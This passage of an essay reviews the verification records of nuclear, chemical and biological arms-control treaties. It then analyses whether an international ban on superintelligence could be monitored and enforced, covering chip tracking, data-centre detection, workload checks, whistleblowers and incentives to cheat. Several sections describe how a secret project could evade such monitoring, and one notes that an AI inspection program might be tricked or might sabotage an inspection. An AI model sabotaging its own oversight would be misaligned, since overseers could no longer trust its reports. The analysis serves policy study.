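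The inspectors were much worse at finding sites that countries hadn't declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice. Iraq came close to getting a bomb, which alarmed governments into agreeing on a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it must let inspectors into many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker counts only one country, Iran, that seems to have pursued nuclear weapons under the stronger rules, and inspectors found traces of uranium at three suspect sites there. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. The IAEA is also slow to confirm that countries are complying. For 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger arrangement.

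Detecting a treaty violation doesn't by itself stop the violator. When inspectors first visited North Korea in 1992, they found that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Despite years of diplomacy, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A worldwide network of sensors, built for a test-ban treaty that still isn't in force, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. In Iran's case, the United States and Israel resorted to bombing nuclear facilities, some of which were under IAEA safeguards.

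Those attacks helped cause the failure of the NPT's review conference in 2026. The parties meet about every five years to try to agree on a document about how the treaty is working. They failed in 2015, when the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to criticism of its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that this time the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that a condemnation of the attacks had disappeared from the draft. The president of the conference gave up on 22 May without putting the text to a decision. He then tried to save an agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and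 Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The treaty remains legally binding, and a conference that ends without a final document does much less damage than a country withdrawing from the treaty. But the countries without nuclear weapons have reason to doubt that they are getting what the bargain promised them. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about nearly everything else but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. The next review conference is in 2031.

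### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972. The Soviets regarded inspections as espionage, so each side at first relied on satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases to count and measure missiles, and kept a permanent watch at the gates of a few missile factories. One of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, looked like the SS-25, which was legal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. In 2014 the United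 States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. A successor, START II, never took effect. Another, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no inspections of its own, and Baker quotes an arms-control scholar who called it "domestic political theater". New START, signed in 2010, cut the limits to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons.

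Neither side has seriously accused the other of keeping far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed. The most substantial doubt about compliance with New START's limits arose after inspections had ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

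The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, but the treaties were only part of the reason. The Cold War ended, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. New START never covered warheads in storage or short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, and President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but neither country has the right to inspect the other's forces to check. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START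 for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could if the limits broke down.

The United States wants any new treaty to include China, which has more than 600 warheads. China has long replied that the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, should make deep cuts first. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi did not repeat the demand that the other two countries cut first. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", since the five recognised nuclear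 powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

Some cooperation has outlived the treaty. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a crisis centre around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China could join these arrangements, and that it might even accept New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to reach that number. A limit that doesn't require China to give anything up would be easier to agree on, but it would also achieve less.

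### Germs, nerve gas and lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection body, so a country that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, and President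 Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The claim that they would miss cheats is hard to dismiss, because a factory can grow vaccines and weapons in the same tanks, and a cheat who destroys the evidence before an inspection can grow a new supply from a tiny sample.

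The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It bans chemical weapons altogether, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks both military sites and ordinary chemical plants. No other treaty has eliminated so much of an existing weapon. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, most of it Russian or American, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

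Several attacks have shown that some states kept chemical weapons or made new ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed scores more in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, but it denied this. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. He survived, but a woman who found the discarded poison died. Another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia for both poisonings, but it denied involvement.

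Inspectors who can account for thousands of tonnes of chemical agents may still miss the few grams needed for an assassination. This weakness is tolerable for chemical weapons, because a few grams won't win a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

In 1995 governments banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them. The ban is a protocol to an existing convention on inhumane weapons, and it has no inspections. The United States cancelled one such laser project shortly before delegates agreed on the text, and a Chinese company had already offered a blinding laser for sale. Armies still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, which the protocol allows. No army is confirmed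 to have used a purpose-built blinding laser on a large scale, though it is hard to tell how many armies would have wanted one.

### What successful treaties have in common

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. A limit is more desirable when the weapon is horrible and has little military use. Feasibility depends partly on how many countries have to cooperate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) puts clear lines between what is allowed and what is forbidden first in its list of conditions. It adds that agreements are harder to maintain when many countries can get the technology, or when one country's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

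Arms control also depends on inspection, which can fail by revealing too much or too little. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that shows whether a state is complying without exposing it to attack. Suppose a country hides its missiles in a forest because it fears a surprise attack. An inspector who counts the missiles also learns where they are. If the country refuses the inspection, its rival can't tell whether it has ten missiles or a hundred, and builds more of its own.

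According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arms-control treaties are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from permitted ones, and when it isn't closely integrated with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. A long-range missile in its silo meets both conditions fairly well, while a fermentation tank meets neither.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each treaty met the four conditions that scholars mention most often.

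| Treaty | Military value | Clear line | Countries that had the weapon | Inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | High | Yes, for battleships | Five main navies | None | Lasted about 14 years, with some cheating on size |
| NPT | High | Partly, since nuclear fuel plants can also serve a weapons programme | Five | Good at declared sites, weaker elsewhere | Nine countries have the bomb, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
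| INF Treaty | Moderate | Yes | Mainly two | Strong | 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 |
| START and New START | High, but each side kept plenty | Yes | Mainly two | Strong until 2020 | Large cuts, no binding limits since February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubtful | No | A few | None | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low for strong armies | Mostly | Eight that declared stocks | Strong | All declared stocks destroyed, later attacks with sarin and Novichok |
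| Blinding lasers protocol | Low | Fairly | Almost none | None | No known large-scale use |

No single condition seems to be necessary for a treaty to hold. The laser protocol has held without inspections, and the NPT has mostly held even though nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to the countries that have them. Low military value isn't sufficient, because many soldiers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use, but the Soviet Union built an enormous arsenal of them anyway. Inspection has the best record of the four conditions. As far as anyone knows, none of the three treaties with strong inspections suffered cheating on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program.

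The table also oversimplifies "success". *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in these negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. New START did little for disarmament, because it left each side with enough warheads to destroy the other. But it made a surprise build-up much harder, so someone who wanted stability could reasonably call it a success.

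### How far the evidence goes

Seven treaties are too few to establish which conditions matter. If each of the four conditions is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, so at least nine have no example in the table. Scholars have other cases, such as the bans on poison gas, landmines and cluster bombs, but not hundreds. The cases also aren't independent, since governments agreed the INF Treaty, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention within six years of one another, as the Cold War was ending. Good inspections may have made these treaties work, or friendlier relations may have produced both the inspections and the compliance.

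According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between rivals possible. Gorbachev seems to be an example, since he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, even though the missiles had changed little since before he took office.

Military value is especially hard to judge after the fact. If armies give up a weapon, analysts can easily conclude that they never much wanted it, and low military value then explains every success. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to rate the weapons before knowing what happened to the treaties.

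The inspection record is also less reassuring than it sounds. Baker found that the strongest inspection system in each type of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, but each had faced few or no known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches only 37 per cent of cheats has about a one in twenty chance of catching three out of three. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered. However, many secret nuclear programmes did eventually come to light, partly because governments change and countries that build a bomb usually want others to know.

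Some critics think the record is misleading. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to expose violations because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps observing treaties long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). The strategist Colin Gray went further in his 1992 book *House of Cards*, arguing that countries hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, so only countries that don't need it can reach agreements. The collapse of the INF Treaty and the expiry of New START as relations with Russia worsened both fit his argument. But the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other when they agreed in the INF Treaty to destroy 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

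## Would a ban on superintelligence be harder to verify and enforce than those treaties?

Algorithms are harder to inspect than missiles or uranium because they have no mass and can fit on a memory card. A ban on superintelligence would therefore depend on monitoring what developers need to use algorithms, mainly chips, electricity and skilled people. The table roughly compares superintelligence with the three kinds of weapon that treaties have tried hardest to control. Breakout time is how long a party needs to obtain what a treaty bans after deciding to break it.

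| | Superintelligence | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can see | Chip factories and large data centres, but not ideas or small sites | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Stockpiles and factories | Very little, since tanks for vaccines look the same |
| Civilian uses | Existing AI, across the whole economy | Power and medicine | Most of the chemical industry | Medicine and farming |
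| Capable actors | A few companies now, many more if the computing needed falls | Nine states have them, and a few dozen more could build them | Most industrial states and some terrorists | Most states with a drug industry, perhaps small groups |
| Breakout time | Unknown, but much shorter if the chips still exist | Weeks to years, depending on what a state already has | Weeks to months | Days to months |
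| Gain from cheating | Possibly world dominance, possibly everyone's death | Large | Small for strong armies | Doubtful |
| Means of enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and, in some proposals, strikes | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | Sanctions, and missile strikes on Syria | Complaints to the UN Security Council |

AI hardware is a bit like nuclear material, because it is expensive and few companies can make it. AI software is closer to a germ culture, because anyone who gets a copy can make more.

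Suppose a government signs the ban and then hides 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a frozen-food warehouse. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for a cluster of 16, these chips would take about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI agreement prohibits training. This would let the government test banned methods, but it would not produce a superintelligence, since models of this size already exist.

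### Tracing the chips

New chips are the easiest thing to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could record every AI chip at the factory and track it until it was installed in a monitored building. If that failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

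No such international register exists, and the present American export controls can be evaded. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. American officials began investigating it in 2024. Megaspeed also rented out computing power in Southeast Asia, so Chinese companies could use chips that never entered China. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify their users. A treaty might work better than export controls, because China would be helping to track the chips instead of trying to buy them, but any government that wanted to cheat could still use smugglers.

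Tracing chips from the factory also misses those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as the warehouse needs.

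### Finding the data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or cooling towers to remove the heat. This equipment looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is big enough to hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a small test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis to show that companies' announcements don't always match what is happening on the ground.

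A warehouse holding a thousand chips would probably go undetected. The chips need about a megawatt and ordinary air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets. Electricity records might reveal a data centre, because it uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so does a frozen-food warehouse. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

The number of sites to search also grows quickly when smaller ones are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could manage that many, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already covers more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have 200 false alarms to investigate,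 and the warehouse might not be on their list of sites.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000. But they rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out whether it is running an existing model, which the MIRI agreement allows, or training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which could start fairly soon, are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence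 agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. They designed all six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so the layers would not cover the warehouse.

One technical approach is to record everything and check a sample later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) suggests fitting devices to every cable that carries data in or out of a data centre. The devices would calculate a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matches the code. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes rerunning a random selection of recorded work on trusted computers. If 1 per cent of the records were false, checking 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent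 chance of catching at least one. But the check would miss unrecorded work, so inspectors must also confirm that the records account for everything the chips could have done.

Power use might reveal some of this unrecorded work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Testing a chip in a laboratory is a sensible start, but it is much easier than monitoring a data centre whose owner is trying to disguise what it does. Cryptography is further ahead in verifying how models are run than how they are trained, though training is the more important half of the problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove, in milliseconds instead of minutes, that a server ran the model it was supposed to run, but it doesn't cover training.

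The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, governments could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

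On-site inspectors, however, see more than they need to. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes how, in the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because inspections were also an opportunity for spying. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI, because better tools for analysing inspection data would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets. Governments worried about their secrets would then restrict the data.

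### Monitoring research and researchers

People working on a secret AI project might report it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best for finding secret projects. He suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial crime between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, and that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If each member of a project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 members would have a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one with ten members would have about a 10 per cent chance.

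The chance could be far lower in a police state, which may explain how the Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme for so long.

Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Scher proposes auditors who work there full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. He also proposes AI programs that read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors don't see the company's secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the company had not tricked the program and that the program was not sabotaging the inspection. This again raises the problem of trusting a machine's report, although the reviewing program could be much weaker than a superintelligence. Testing the companies' models might help too, since an unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

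Small experiments are the biggest gap in verification. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to come up with about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, the team may need few people or none, leaving few or no potential whistleblowers.

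### Better algorithms and stolen copies

Critics of a ban argue that a warehouse of chips will become more dangerous every year. If the computing needed for a given capability continues to fall by a factor of three a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 in a little over four years. It will then fit in a shipping container instead of a building that a satellite can probably find.

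Supporters reply that this is why they want to restrict research. Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would reduce frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the same shrinking would take about 42 years even at 10 per cent. He calls his figure speculative, and progress may not be steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against one that has to last 20 years.

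Software is also easy to copy. A spy can carry a stolen model in a pocket, and no treaty can delete the copy. Scher doubts that companies could keep their models safe from a well-resourced state. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and a ban on training would leave no newer models to steal. This works only if the ban starts before anybody has trained a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments would need to find far more chips.

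The objection that a research ban would be intrusive is harder to dismiss. Inspectors would read researchers' code, interview them and perhaps put monitoring software on their work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, though he thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter. Governments also already restrict publication about nuclear weapons design. But physicists could at least tell a bomb design from other physics, whereas a faster way to train language models might also help doctors read scans, and officials would have to decide whether the ban covered it.

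### What happens when somebody cheats

Enforcement of the MIRI agreement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect, if they work at all. A government that openly broke the agreement could throw out the inspectors and start training the same day. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. The actual breakout time is unknown because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take.

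Scher and colleagues accept that if chips are allowed to exist, a country that breaks the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence too quickly for others to stop it. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement will make up for the shorter warning time.

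Chips could also be designed to slow down or stop unless a regulator regularly renews their licence, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. A country would then gain much less by expelling inspectors. However, whoever controlled the renewals could shut down another country's AI industry. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Nvidia was rebuked in China in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Several governments could share control, each having to approve a training run before it started, but nobody has built a prototype of such a system.

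The last resort is force. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Large data centres are easy targets, but governments can't bomb a hidden warehouse they haven't found. Governments also make mistakes. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Even an accurate strike can backfire, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme.

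The threat of force is most credible against countries that can't retaliate. The two countries most likely to build a superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, or the United States bombed one in Inner Mongolia, the resulting war might kill more people than most AI accidents would. Between these two, the more credible threat is probably that if one starts training again, so will the other. Keeping chips in monitored buildings makes this threat stronger, because the country that obeyed the agreement could catch up quickly, but it also means that both countries could start racing at any time.

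### Why give up an advantage?

Even perfect inspections wouldn't give a government a reason to join a ban. Daley argues that monitoring is attractive when neither country expects a small lead to last, because both then want to avoid surprises. But if a large enough lead would bring lasting dominance, the leader has no incentive to take part. Vice President Vance has warned that slowing down could hand the advantage to China, according to Free Times. Less ambitious cooperation is slow too. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

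Some American advisers want to prepare for an agreement without committing to one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now, though they aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. They also recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. If Daley is right, a longer lead could also make the United States less willing to sign.

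A related objection is that if honest governments obey a ban and a dishonest one breaks it, the dishonest one wins a race it might otherwise have lost. Supporters can reply that a secret project has fewer chips and researchers than an open one, and can't publish or recruit. Scher and colleagues would add that winning doesn't help a government if the superintelligence it builds kills it. Whether that would happen depends on alignment, and a simple calculation shows how much.

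### How alignment changes the incentive to cheat

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a state faces no rival and is deciding whether to build a superintelligence in breach of the ban. If it works safely, the state gains G. If it fails, the state loses L. When the chance of success is p, building is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and staying within the ban is worth nothing. The state gains by building only if

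p > L/(G + L).

If the loss from failure would equal the gain from success (L = G), the state needs a chance of success above 50 per cent to expect to gain from cheating. If the loss would be nine times the gain (L = 9G), it needs more than 90 per cent. The risk that a state might destroy itself by secretly building a superintelligence is an advantage no nuclear treaty has had, since a state that secretly builds an atomic bomb can expect to end up with one.

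A proof that safe alignment is impossible would set p to zero and remove the motive, if governments believed it. No existing proof does this. If alignment is merely difficult, states will disagree about p, and the most optimistic one will decide what happens. Suppose that ten states could build a superintelligence, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of convincing itself that p is above 90 per cent. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

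Punishment can deter some optimistic states if others are likely to stop them before they finish building a superintelligence. Suppose a state puts its chance of success at 95 per cent and the loss from failure (L) at nine times the gain from success (G). It then expects to gain 0.5G by building. If other states have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it in time, the penalty for being caught must exceed 0.5G to deter it, and no realistic sanction is that large. If they have a 90 per cent chance, a penalty of about 0.06G is enough.

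Fear of a rival changes the answer much more. Suppose that if the state holds back, there is a probability q that a rival will build a superintelligence instead. The rival has the same chance of success p. If the rival succeeds, our state loses G, because the rival dominates it, and if the rival fails, our state loses L along with everyone else. Assume also that building first would stop the rival from trying. The state now does better by building if

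p/(1 − p) > (L/G) × (1 − q)/(1 + q).

If the loss from disaster is nine times the gain from success (L = 9G), the chance of success a state needs to justify building falls from 90 per cent with no rival to 75 per cent when the rival has a 50 per cent chance of building (q), and to 50 per cent when q is 80 per cent. If the rival is certain to build, any chance of success is enough, because the state faces the risk of disaster anyway and would rather control the superintelligence itself if disaster is avoided. Two governments could therefore race to build a superintelligence even if both think alignment will probably fail.

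Verification matters mainly because it lowers q. Inspectors who can't rule out every hidden warehouse may still convince a government that its rival is probably not about to succeed. That may be enough to reassure a pessimistic government, but an optimistic one will need much more. This is a problem for a ban meant to last until researchers solve alignment, because their progress raises p. In the example with no rival, a state that put its chance of success at 60 per cent when the ban began would have no reason to cheat. It would have one once the research pushed its estimate past 90 per cent, possibly years before scientists agreed that it was safe to go ahead.
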